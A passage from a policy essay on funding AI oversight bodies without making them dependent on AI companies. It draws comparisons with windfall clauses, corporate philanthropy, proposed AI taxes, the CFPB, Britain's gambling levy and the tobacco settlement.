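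O'Keefe and colleagues have answers to the more obvious tricks:

- A company might move its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. The contract could count the profits of the parent company and all its subsidiaries together.
- It might pay the profits out to shareholders first. That would be illegal, since a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, and a binding clause creates a debt.
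- It might sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed. But the price would count as profit under the clause, so its shareholders would lose money unless the buyer paid the full value.

They expect that other loopholes remain. They also accept that a company with such profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and might bribe or threaten the people meant to enforce the contract. They suggest precautions such as making the company pay the other side's legal fees and giving the recipients access to any AI that would help the company in court. These precautions would help in an ordinary lawsuit, but much less against a company that no longer feared the courts.

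Shareholders might also sue to stop the payments. O'Keefe and colleagues think a Delaware court would refuse, because the recipients would have contractual rights and would have done nothing wrong. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a later legal analysis, looks mainly at English law. It is less confident, and treats the lack of a satisfactory remedy for a broken promise as a serious weakness.

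Somebody also has to bring the case, and if the money is for humanity in general, nobody in particular has much reason to spend years in court over it. Naming a few watchdogs as recipients would give them a reason to sue, but they would then be suing a company they were supposed to judge impartially.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of recipients open. They want the money to do a lot of good, under accountable managers whom the public accepts as legitimate. To make companies willing to sign, they suggest giving the companies some influence over the spending. A charity that treats malaria might tolerate that influence, but a watchdog could hardly accept it. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* discusses the related complaint that the clause takes profits from a broad group of investors and puts them under the chief executive's control. Paying the money into a trust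 that the company doesn't run would largely answer this complaint, provided the company didn't pick the trustees.

The biggest problem for oversight is that the money would come too late. By the time a company owes much, it has already built and sold AI that earns more than a trillion dollars a year, and the most important safety tests should have come earlier. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that they designed the clause for one unlikely scenario and that other policies should deal with the rest. That is a fair defense, but it means the clause can't be the main source of money for watchdogs.

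One of their variants, a clause that depends on a company's market value, would do better because market value can rise years before profits do. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November 2026, which is more than 1% of world output. Its cash flow for the first half of the year was only $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company with little profit would struggle to pay in cash, but it could pay in shares, as AI companies now do with their largest gifts.

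### Who controls the AI fortunes?

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and the foundation will get more shares if the company reaches a valuation milestone. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", a category that could plausibly include outside watchdogs. The foundation gave no time frame for spending the money, as Fortune (2026) notes.

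The OpenAI Foundation's actual grants have been much smaller, though they are growing fast. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. In 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American nonprofits for work such as technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025). In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year.

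The board that oversees these grants also controls OpenAI, and the foundation's main asset is its stake in the company. If the board funded a watchdog whose report on a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose $1.3 billion at the October 2025 valuation, more than the minimum it planned to spend on everything that year. The board might fund the watchdog anyway, since its mission is to make AI benefit everyone, but it would have a financial reason not to.

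*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) details the three parts of Anthropic's giving. The company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $74 billion on November 23. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline, its board may add another 2% of the company. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to groups such as workers who lose out because of AI. It won't use the shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will decide who gets the money unless it gives outsiders a role in governing the fund.

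Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their own shares. The pledges were worth $112 billion at the share sale's price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Unlike a windfall clause, they aren't legally binding. The company's filing describes them as "voluntary, revocable", and the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom.

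Anthropic's founders would lose little of their control by giving their shares away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company the founders own together has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust elects most of the board. Sataua calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stake and still help decide how to cast those votes. A watchdog that took a founder's money would therefore have a donor who still helped run the company it was watching.

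Staff donations are more scattered. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation program. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. Canelakes reports an estimate of $23 billion in pledges and $53 billion in matching gifts, at $95 a share. Most of these employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Many gifts will also pass through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum yearly payout, so the money may take years to reach recipients.

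AI companies also pay jointly into a fund for safety research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, started the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with a little over $10 million from those companies and several philanthropists. An outside institute initially ran the fund, advised by a committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies.

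| Source of money | Approximate size | Who chooses the recipients | Who gains if the company's value rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion stake (October 2025) | The foundation, whose board also controls OpenAI | The foundation |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion (November 2026) | Anthropic | The fund, which may also get more shares |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion (November 2026) | Each founder | The recipients, and the founders through the shares they keep |
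| Anthropic's staff, with matching gifts | $76 billion (November 2026) | Mostly the staff | The recipients, and the staff through the shares they keep |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million at its start (2023) | At its start, an outside institute with expert advisers | The companies that donated, but not the fund |

The staff money looks like the most promising source for watchdogs, because thousands of people will decide separately where it goes, and no single manager could cut off a group that criticised the company. But these donors all work for the same company and hold its shares, so a harsh report could annoy many of them at once and lower the value of what they had left to give. METR, for one, refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, so it can't receive this money directly.

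A watchdog that received shares could at least sell them immediately, so that its savings no longer depended on the company's fortunes. Its chances of another gift would still depend on them, so a single large endowment would leave it much freer than a smaller grant every year. If it invested $200 million at a return of 5%, for example, it could spend $10 million a year without asking anybody for more.

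The donors might not keep their promises. Google said in 2004 that it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to good causes, and followed through the next year. The record of very rich individuals is worse. Fortune (2026) reports that critics of the Giving Pledge, under which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, say most signers haven't yet done so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

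In 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That counts against the idea that AI companies will fund only groups that are friendly to them. Still, a company that supports regulation in general may be less willing to fund a group that wants to stop one of its own products.

### Does the money change what researchers say?

The best evidence on whether funding biases research comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured its product. Standard checks on the quality of the studies' methods didn't explain the difference. A sponsor can get a better result without dishonesty, for example by comparing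 its drug with a weak alternative.

Research on AI funding has mostly measured how common industry money is. In a 2021 study of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of scientists. But widespread funding isn't evidence of bias, and they didn't test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions.

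A 2020 study by Joel Klinger and colleagues is more informative about the choice of topics. They compared AI papers by company researchers with those by academics. The company researchers concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on the social and ethical effects of AI. Most of them were company employees, who would be expected to work on what their employers sell, so a grant probably has a weaker effect on an outside researcher.

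A bias in which topics get funded may be the greater danger for a watchdog because it is so hard to see. Suppose a donor pays for tests of whether models can help make biological weapons, but never for studies of whether companies keep their safety promises. Every paper could be honest, and the public would still learn very little about the companies' conduct.

The windfall clause report shows how hard these effects are to judge. O'Keefe and colleagues disclose that OpenAI helped fund it, and they cite OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits as a precedent. The report also discusses at length how a company might evade the clause, which a funder seeking flattery would be unlikely to want. But it focuses on who should benefit from advanced AI and mostly leaves aside who should control it, and readers can't tell from the text whether the funding influenced that focus.

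### Britain's gambling levy

Britain tried for years to fund research into gambling harm, and its prevention and treatment, with voluntary donations from gambling companies. A 2005 law let the government impose a levy, but ministers held that power in reserve. Instead, companies had to donate to an approved organisation each year as a condition of their licences. There was no minimum donation, and some companies gave as little as £1. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money, suggested 0.1% of a company's gross gambling yield, which is what the company keeps of its customers' stakes after paying out winnings.

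Critics complained that research and education funded this way focused too much on gamblers' self-control and too little on addictive products and advertising. GambleAware said that the companies had no say in its decisions, and it supported a compulsory levy. But a donor can harm a watchdog's reputation even without asking for favors. In 2022 England's National Health Service stopped taking GambleAware's money for gambling clinics, partly because patients disliked using services that the industry had paid for.

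The government finally introduced the levy in April 2025. Most online gambling companies pay 1.1% of their yield, while betting shops and casinos pay 0.5%. Some smaller parts of the industry, such as charity lotteries, pay as little as 0.1%. An online company with a yield of £500 million now owes £5.5 million a year. Under the old voluntary system, GambleAware would have suggested that it give £500,000, but it could have given just £1.

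Half of the levy goes to treatment through the health service, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of science, oversees most of the research money. The industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission, collects the levy, but gambling companies can't choose who receives the money or withhold it after an unwelcome study.

The levy raised about £120 million in its first year, more than the £100 million the government had expected. The change was hard on some organisations that had relied on the old system. GambleAware announced that it would close by the end of March 2026, and charities it had funded had to apply to new public bodies instead. It is too early to know whether researchers now study different questions or whether fewer people come to harm.

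The levy shows that a government can replace an industry's donations with a predictable charge and raise more money. But Britain took twenty years to use a power it already had, and the voluntary donations probably contributed to the delay by making the levy seem less necessary. Promises from AI companies could delay a levy in the same way, even though the sums needed for oversight are small. At Britain's lowest rate, 0.1%, a charge on Anthropic's revenue would have raised $16.3 million in the first half of 2026, more than the federal testing center gets in a year.

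## Does sending the money through the treasury remove the dependence?

Britain's gambling levy goes to fixed purposes, so the companies can still see what their money pays for. A government could break that link too by taxing AI companies, putting the money in the treasury with its other revenue, and having the legislature vote the overseer an ordinary budget. A developer angry about a failed test could not then take its fees to another supervisor, as Countrywide did, or bargain over deadlines when the fees came up for renewal, as drug companies do with the FDA.

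The overseer would still have the legislature to worry about. In the earlier example, a strict decision cost Regulator A $0.5 million in expectation, because lobbying made a one-quarter cut in its $40 million of public money five percentage points more likely. If the legislature supplied the whole $100 million budget, the same lobbying would cost A

0.05 × 0.25 × $100 million = $1.25 million

That is far less than the $6.5 million Regulator B stood to lose, but more than Regulator A lost when most of its money came from an assessment that companies couldn't avoid. Tax funding looks clearly better than fees that companies can withdraw. Whether it is also better than a compulsory charge depends on how easily companies can influence the legislature.

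The US government could pay for AI oversight without a special AI tax. It collects about $5 trillion a year, and the $100 million that Obernolte thinks the federal testing center needs is 0.002% of that. People who want to tax AI mostly have much bigger plans for the money.

### What the proposed AI taxes would pay for

In August 2026 three House Democrats, Casar, Foushee and Jacobs, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Large AI companies would owe 2% of the value of the tokens they sell or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is higher (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%. At 3%, Anthropic would have owed about $489 million on its revenue for the first half of 2026, enough to run a testing center that costs $100 million a year for nearly five years. But the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration,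 which would create jobs in areas such as housing and child care. Casar's announcement of the bill, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), mentions no money for oversight.

Other proposals have similar priorities. Senator Ron Wyden's draft plan would end some tax breaks for data centers and charge their operators a share of their gross receipts. He asked for comments on how to use the money but wants to prioritize people harmed by economic change, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centers' energy use and invest the proceeds in workers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that the government tax revenue from the use of models at 3% and redistribute the proceeds. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, wants AI tax revenue to go straight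 to ordinary people instead of into general government spending, PYMNTS reports. Yang's approach would leave nothing for an overseer unless Congress made an exception.

Senator Bernie Sanders would take shares instead of cash. His June 2026 bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held half of the total. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million, which would halve every other owner's stake. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly payout from the fund could give every American more than $1,000.

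A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors for the companies' boards. These directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and nobody could sue them for it. The fund would therefore do some oversight from inside the companies. The fund would also pay the commission's running costs. The bill's list of uses for the $350 billion payout includes direct payments and needs such as health care and housing, but not a testing agency, although 0.03% of the payout would be enough to fund one.

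Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The general idea of a public wealth fund has wider support. Sanders's bill cites proposals for such funds from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Sam Altman met Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in OpenAI.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, has come closest to setting aside money for oversight. His "AI dividend" would combine a token tax, public stakes in frontier developers and changes to the tax code, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes a plan with the same elements, which would split the revenue among payments to Americans, help for workers, and public infrastructure to govern AI safely.

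| Proposal | What the government would take | Main use of the money | Money for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | A share of token sales or AI revenue | Public jobs | None mentioned |
| Wyden | A share of data centers' gross receipts | Not settled; help for people harmed by economic change is a priority | Not settled |
| Sanders | Half the shares of large AI companies | Direct payments and public services | The fund's own commission |
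| Bores's AI dividend | A token tax and rights to buy shares | Payments to Americans and help for workers | One of three uses |

The public stakes in the Citizens Union plan would be warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price well above today's. Warrants would give the government a financial incentive to favor risk-taking. Suppose a share costs $100 today and the warrant lets the government buy it for $200. If the company develops its technology cautiously and the share reaches $150, the warrant is worthless. If the company gambles and has an even chance of reaching $300 or going bankrupt, the average share price is still $150, but the warrant is worth $50 on average. The government would gain from the gamble as an investor, although it would also have to deal with any harm the company did.

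Axios reports that political groups funded by AI billionaires have already spent heavily to defeat Bores's campaign for Congress. The groups favor faster AI development, and Bores campaigned on AI safety and regulation as well as the dividend, so the spending doesn't show what they thought of the dividend. But it is the kind of influence Stigler described, and would work equally well against a legislator who wanted a bigger budget for a tax-funded overseer.

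An AI tax would also give lobbyists many details to contest. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked how anyone would identify a single token or robot for tax purposes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If general revenue funded the overseer, its budget at least wouldn't depend on how such questions were settled.

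### The testing center loses its directors

CAISSI, the federal testing center, gets its money from taxpayers, so its recent history is a fair test of this kind of funding. Its budget has been small but steady. The administration proposed raising it from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The same request would cut the center's parent agency by 28%, not counting projects that individual members of Congress had added.

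Some of the extra money in the request would pay for research on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. But the first purpose listed is to speed up AI innovation and promote the worldwide use of American AI, including "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". If an agency has to help an industry sell its products, it will find it harder to announce that one of them is dangerous, even if no company withholds a fee.

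Congress hadn't settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026, and temporary funding was due to run out on December 11. Even if Congress votes to fund the center, the money might not reach it. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that, without stronger legal protections, the administration could delay or redirect money for science agencies.

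The administration has affected the center much more through appointments than through its budget. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. It then replaced Burns with Chris Fall during the hiring process, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned after about three months. Kahn reports that no reason was given, but the center was thought to have lost influence in a struggle over which agencies should lead on AI. The head of its parent agency has been acting director since then.

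Other agencies took over some of the most sensitive work. An executive order of June 2 directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. After reports that the center had to stop publishing its own evaluations, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. He argued in his letter that published results help American researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

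In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some people expect it to bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money, according to ABC News. But a tester who works so close to the president's advisers will find it harder to publish something they dislike.

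None of this shows that AI companies set out to weaken the center, and OpenAI publicly asked for the opposite. The danger here is dependence on the president, which could hurt companies as well as help them. Kahn says the administration dropped Burns because of the job at Anthropic. A president who controls the testers could be harsh with one developer and lenient with another, which would give developers a strong reason to seek the White House's favor.

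### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress once tried to protect a tax-funded regulator from this kind of pressure. After the 2008 financial crisis, it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices mortgages, credit cards and other consumer lending. The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so it doesn't have to ask Congress every year. The law let it request what it needed, up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising labor costs. The public ultimately pays, because the Federal Reserve normally sends its profits to the Treasury.

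Under this arrangement, lenders had no fee to withhold, and congressional budget committees had no yearly vote to use as a threat. A trade group for payday lenders challenged it as unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in 2024.

A year later, Congress cut the limit from 12% to 6.5% in the tax and spending law of July 2025, which reduced the most the bureau could request that year from about $823 million to $446 million. Republican leaders on the Senate Banking Committee had wanted zero, but the Senate's procedural adviser ruled that this wouldn't qualify for the budget process they were using, which let them pass the law with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. A separate source of money protected the bureau from routine budget cuts, but only until one party controlled both Congress and the presidency and cared enough to act.

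The protection still helped. Republicans had objected to the bureau's funding since its creation, and in 2017 the House voted to replace it with yearly appropriations. Republicans also controlled the Senate and the presidency, but the Senate didn't agree to the change. The bureau kept its full funding for about fourteen years. Congress could more easily have cut the budget of a regulator that needed a new appropriation every year.

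The president's appointees found other ways to limit the bureau. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter because it had enough in reserve. The administration then tried to dismiss roughly 90% of the staff, which led to a long court fight. In November the Justice Department argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to give the bureau, since the Federal Reserve's expenses had exceeded its income. A federal judge rejected that argument, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. The right to request money did the bureau little good under a director who didn't want the money. Similarly, the FDA had plenty of fee money in 2025 but filled few of its new posts.

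Companies seem to have had a larger part in this than in the testing center's troubles. Banks and other lenders had lobbied against the bureau for years. Technology companies became interested too, because the bureau issued a rule in late 2024 that let it supervise the largest payment apps. Two of the industry's trade groups sued, and Congress canceled the rule in 2025. Elon Musk, whose company X was planning a payment service, had called for abolishing the bureau. By Carpenter and Moss's tests, this is much better evidence of capture, since companies acted and policy moved their way. But many Republicans sincerely believed that the bureau had too much power, so it is hard to know how much of the change the companies caused.

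### Why Britain's institute has steadier money

Like the American center, Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and depends on taxes, but its budget has been much larger and more predictable. DSIT (2025), the science and technology ministry, planned to give it £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million for each of the following four years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over four years, that would raise the institute's yearly budget by half.

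A multi-year spending plan lets the institute hire people for longer and start research that takes time. It also means that a report that annoys a developer doesn't come just before a vote on next year's budget. Britain can make such plans more easily because the governing party usually controls Parliament's votes on spending, whereas an American administration has to win over Congress every year.

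The same feature makes the institute easy to cut, because a government that tried to cut it could meet little resistance in Parliament. The institute is a directorate of the ministry, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes, so it has no separate board to defend it. Ministers also changed its purpose in February 2025, when they dropped the name AI Safety Institute and announced that it would focus on security risks and leave out bias and freedom of speech. DSIT's budget plans are only a guide, and the ministry can move money away from programs that disappoint it.

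Steadier money probably reflects stronger political support rather than better legal protection. Britain also has no developer as large as OpenAI or Anthropic, so strict testing threatens fewer British jobs and less tax revenue. But those companies will provide up to £200 million in free use of their models to a new government laboratory that applies AI to biological threats, twice what the government is spending on the laboratory. Although the gift isn't for the institute, ministers who rely on it may be less eager for a public dispute between the institute and either company.

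### When the government needs the companies to earn more

Companies wouldn't need to lobby if the government itself wanted them to make as much money as possible. If the treasury collected 3% of all AI revenue, an order that delayed a model would cost the government money as well as the developer. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* describes a related conflict. A tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, because a sharp drop in the use of AI would remove much of the tax's revenue.

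At first, the tax would raise too little to make the government very dependent on AI companies. A 3% tax on $200 billion of AI revenue would raise $6 billion, or about 0.1% of what the US government collects. More than four-fifths of what it collects comes from individual income and payroll taxes, which depend mostly on people having jobs. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends research on token taxes because automation could erode this revenue. If it does, token taxes would make a few AI companies, or their customers, some of the government's most important taxpayers.

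Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues explain why that might be dangerous in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight in armies. That need gives citizens some power over the state, even between elections, because a state that badly mistreats or neglects them becomes poorer and weaker. If AI did most of the work and supplied most of the revenue, the state could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself. Citizens could lose influence gradually without anyone planning it, as each government makes reasonable decisions to use more AI and tax it.

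*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this future to the "resource curse" in countries that depend on oil or minerals. Their rulers can get rich without educated workers or a broad tax base, so they often invest little in their people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies with very capable AI to have similar incentives. An AI overseer would be affected early, because its job sometimes requires it to interrupt the government's main source of income.

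Norway is the usual counterexample. It has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still among the world's best-governed democracies. One reason is that it already had honest officials, strong parties and competitive elections when it found the oil. It also limits how much the government depends on each year's oil income. The money goes into a fund that invests abroad, and the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value a year, roughly the return it expects.

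Political scientists disagree about how common the resource curse is. Michael Ross has found that oil tends to help authoritarian rulers stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Countries with weak institutions may have been more likely to depend on oil in the first place.

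That is reassuring for established democracies, but oil made Norway richer without replacing its workers, who still pay a lot of tax and can still go on strike. The more pessimistic argument about AI assumes that most people would lose this power, and no oil state provides a test of that. If AI raises wages and most people keep their jobs, Norway is a much better comparison.

Revenue can weaken a government's oversight of an industry long before then. The US Minerals Management Service regulated the safety of offshore oil and gas companies while also collecting billions of dollars a year from them for the government. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, a national commission concluded that the agency's pursuit of revenue had weakened its attention to safety. The Interior Department split the two jobs between separate bodies. The agency didn't keep most of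 the money it collected, so the dependence on oil revenue was mainly the government's rather than the agency's.

Sanders's fund would tie the government to AI more closely than Norway's fund ties its government to oil. It would hold shares in AI companies, and under the bill it couldn't be forced to sell them to make payouts. Young AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the commission might have to press them for cash. Voters would also have a stake in the companies' value. If a strict safety rule cut that value by 10%, the yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $100 per person. Alaskans already get checks from a fund built on oil money, and according to Sanders's bill, these fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. People who rely on such checks are unlikely to welcome another cut.

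The American Action Forum objects in *An End to AI Competition* that government directors would have perverse incentives and might slow innovation. The opposite incentive could be just as bad for safety, since a government that owned half of every developer would lose money when its own regulator delayed a model. The bill tries to prevent this by making public safety one of the commission's goals and protecting commissioners from dismissal without good cause. But presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the protection from dismissal might not last.

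### What the tobacco settlement did to the states

American states have shown how a government can come to depend on an industry it wants to restrain. Many sued cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the four largest companies, which agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. The settlement tied the payments to how many cigarettes people bought.

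Leaving out inflation and some smaller adjustments, the formula for a year in which sales are below their 1997 level is

payment = base payment × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − this year's sales ÷ 1997 sales)]

With a base payment of $9 billion and sales 20% below the 1997 level, the companies owe about $7.2 billion, so the fall in smoking costs the states nearly $1.8 billion that year. The states could also lose money if the companies in the settlement lost customers to cheaper rivals outside it. To avoid that, the states had to pass and enforce laws that made the rivals pay too. The states therefore had a reason to protect the market share of the companies they had just sued.

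Many states wanted the money sooner, so they sold bonds that they would repay from future settlement income. In 2014 the news organization ProPublica counted about $36 billion of these bonds outstanding. States and other governments had raised $3 billion from one especially expensive kind and promised to repay $64 billion. Jody Sindelar and Tracy Falba argued in 2004 that selling the bonds could reduce the conflict of interest, since investors would bear the loss if people smoked less. That works if the investors have no claim on the state's other money. But some states promised to help with repayments if the settlement income fell short, so taxpayers kept much of the risk.

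The conflict became obvious in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond as a guarantee that it would pay if it lost. It warned that the bond might bankrupt it and that it might miss a $2.6 billion payment due to the states in April. More than 30 states then asked the court to require a smaller bond, and the judge cut it to about $6.8 billion.

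The states reasonably argued that a company should be able to appeal without going bankrupt first, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005. But they wouldn't normally take such an interest in one company's appeal. The settlement supplied less than 2% of their general budgets at the time. Many states were short of money that year, so even this small share was enough to make them defend a company most of them had sued a few years earlier. An AI tax might affect a government's behavior long before it became a major source of revenue.

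The states also spent little of the money on the problem that had justified the lawsuits. In recent years they have spent about 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2008 that if every state had funded these programs at the federally recommended level from 1995, the country would have had between 2.2 million and 7.1 million fewer smokers by 2003. An AI overseer would probably face similar competition for the revenue from an AI tax.

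Yet smoking kept falling, from about 24% of American adults in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. Cigarette sales fell by more than 60% between 1998 and 2022. States banned smoking in workplaces and restaurants and repeatedly raised cigarette taxes, even though fewer sales meant smaller settlement payments. The settlement itself helped, because the companies raised their prices to pay for it. Dependence on tobacco money made the states do some embarrassing things, but it didn't stop them from acting against smoking, though perhaps smoking would have fallen faster without that dependence.

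The states had an advantage that an AI regulator may lack, because raising cigarette taxes, one of the best ways to reduce smoking, also raises money. Suppose a state sells 100 million packs a year at $8 each, including $2 in tax. If it adds 80 cents to the tax, sales might fall by about 4%, but its tax revenue would rise from $200 million to about $269 million. The extra $69 million would easily make up for a small drop in settlement payments. Delaying a dangerous AI model for three months would bring the treasury no extra money, and under a tax on AI revenue it would lose some.

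## Which funding rules weaken the companies' hold on the overseer?

A charge that raises only enough to cover the overseer's costs avoids the conflict of interest that a tax on AI revenue creates, because the government earns nothing extra when the companies sell more. But it can still leave the overseer dependent on the companies. The legal rules for setting, collecting and spending the money determine how dependent it becomes.

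### Setting the charge and keeping it coming

The most useful rule is probably that nobody negotiates the amount with the companies. If a law fixes the sum, or a formula for it, the companies can't demand thirty-day tests in exchange for paying. But a fixed sum goes out of date. Suppose a law gives an AI overseer $100 million a year, rising 3% annually for inflation, while the cost of its work grows 30% a year. After five years the overseer has $116 million and needs $371 million. It must then ask for more, which gives the companies a chance to bargain. A formula based on the overseer's actual costs would keep up, provided somebody outside the overseer checks those costs.

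The overseer also has to be free to say how much funding it needs. The National Academies committee couldn't fully determine what resources the FDA's leaders thought they needed, because by convention federal agencies don't publicly state needs that differ from the president's budget.

If companies must pay for oversight as a condition of operating, they can't withhold the money without losing their market. But a regulator may never use that penalty, because few officials would shut down a model with millions of users over a disputed invoice. A rule that companies must pay first and sue later, with interest on late payments, is milder and easier to enforce.

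Dropping the expiry date from a fee law would end the bargaining at each renewal. Zelenay, a critic of the drug fees, proposed this in 2005 to reduce the industry's bargaining power, according to the National Academies. But a bad law might then last longer, because renewals give legislators a chance to fix it. Congress used past renewals to let the FDA spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval. A legislature could instead review the fee every five years but let it continue if no new law passes, so that the overseer's funding doesn't lapse.

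### Spending and saving it

Pooling the companies' payments stops a company from rewarding or punishing the people who examine it. A central fund was part of the system that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. But pooling also makes careful companies pay for supervising careless ones. Billing each company for the work it causes would be fairer, but the overseer could then raise its income by finding more work.

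The overseer should be able to spend the pool on tests, enforcement and monitoring models after release. Otherwise the companies can keep money from the work they like least. The National Academies committee preferred tax money for the FDA's safety work, but if fees had to pay for it, the committee wanted Congress to greatly reduce the restrictions on spending them. The committee understood that fees at other American agencies came without significant conditions of this kind, which suggests that the FDA's conditions came from its bargain with the drug companies and aren't inevitable with industry funding. More freedom makes waste harder to spot, so the overseer would need to publish what it spent.

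A reserve protects the overseer against a shutdown, a lawsuit or a company that pays late. It should be big enough to replace the largest company's payment for as long as a dispute might last, which could be a lot of money for an AI overseer with few payers. Companies will object to paying for work the overseer hasn't done yet, and a legislature short of cash may be tempted to take the savings.

Capping the share any one company pays would reduce the damage from such a dispute. With five companies paying, the cap can't be below 20% unless someone else also contributes.

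### Board seats and meetings

If the overseer is a private body with a board, a majority of public members prevents the companies from outvoting everyone else on the budget and priorities. The board may lose some technical knowledge as a result. The public majority can also weaken over time. Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about FINRA's board called "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest shift and the board moves away from the public's priorities. For example, a public member might join a law firm with AI clients or buy shares in a developer. Checking for conflicts every year, not only on appointment, would catch some of these changes. Having someone other than the existing board choose the public members would also help.

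Publishing records of meetings makes private bargaining harder, but it doesn't give the public an equal say, as the FDA's published minutes of its fee talks show. It may also push awkward conversations into phone calls. An AI overseer would have to leave trade secrets and security flaws out of its records, but it could still publish who met whom, when, and on what subject.

### Separating the standards from the testing tools

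Instead of limiting how much influence industry money buys, Nguyen and colleagues would limit which jobs it can pay for. Their July 2026 design for an AI standards body has three parts:

- Only non-industry money would pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean.
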